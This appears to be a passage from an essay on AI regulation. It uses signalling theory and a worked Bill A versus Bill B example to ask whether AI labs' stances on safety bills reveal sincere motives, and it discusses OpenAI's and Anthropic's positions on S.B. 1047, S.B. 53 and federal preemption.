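A sincere lab might oppose an expensive rule because a cheaper one would do more good. Calling that lab insincere would be unfair and would encourage bad laws. In Spence's example, if half the workers were good and nobody bought education, everyone would earn 1.5. With education, good workers keep only 1.25 after paying for it, and the others earn 1. Both groups are worse off, even though education correctly identifies the good workers. A law that made labs spend heavily just to prove their sincerity could be equally wasteful.

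Suppose Bill A has a net cost to the lab of 3 and a public benefit that a sincere lab values at 4, while Bill B has a net cost of 1 and a public benefit of 6. A sincere lab and a self-interested one would both prefer B, so legislators can't infer a lab's motives from that preference. They should choose B if the lab's estimate of the benefits is right, and check that estimate with people who don't work for the lab.

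The lab's motives become clearer if B isn't available. A sincere lab values A at 1 more than no law, so it should normally support A. But B is worth 5 to it, so if passing A would cut the chance of getting B later by more than 20 percentage points, the lab does better to oppose A and wait.

A lab that holds out for this reason should be working hard to pass B by drafting a text, looking for sponsors and continuing to ask for it after A has failed. OpenAI preferred federal rules to S.B. 1047, but the federal bills it said it had endorsed would have required nothing of it. Anthropic had a better case in 2024, because it asked for weaker enforcement before harm occurred but wanted developers to share liability afterward. Its case weakened when it endorsed S.B. 53, which left that liability out.

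A lab may also argue that officials don't yet know enough to write strict rules. If so, it should support giving them the power to tighten the rules as they learn. Anthropic's October draft gave the Commerce Department no such power, although it would have overridden many state laws. Hashim reports that Nat Purser of the auditing research group AVERI criticised that combination, saying that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". A lab that supported such a power would be accepting future burdens it couldn't predict, which a lab that only wanted an undemanding rule would try to avoid.
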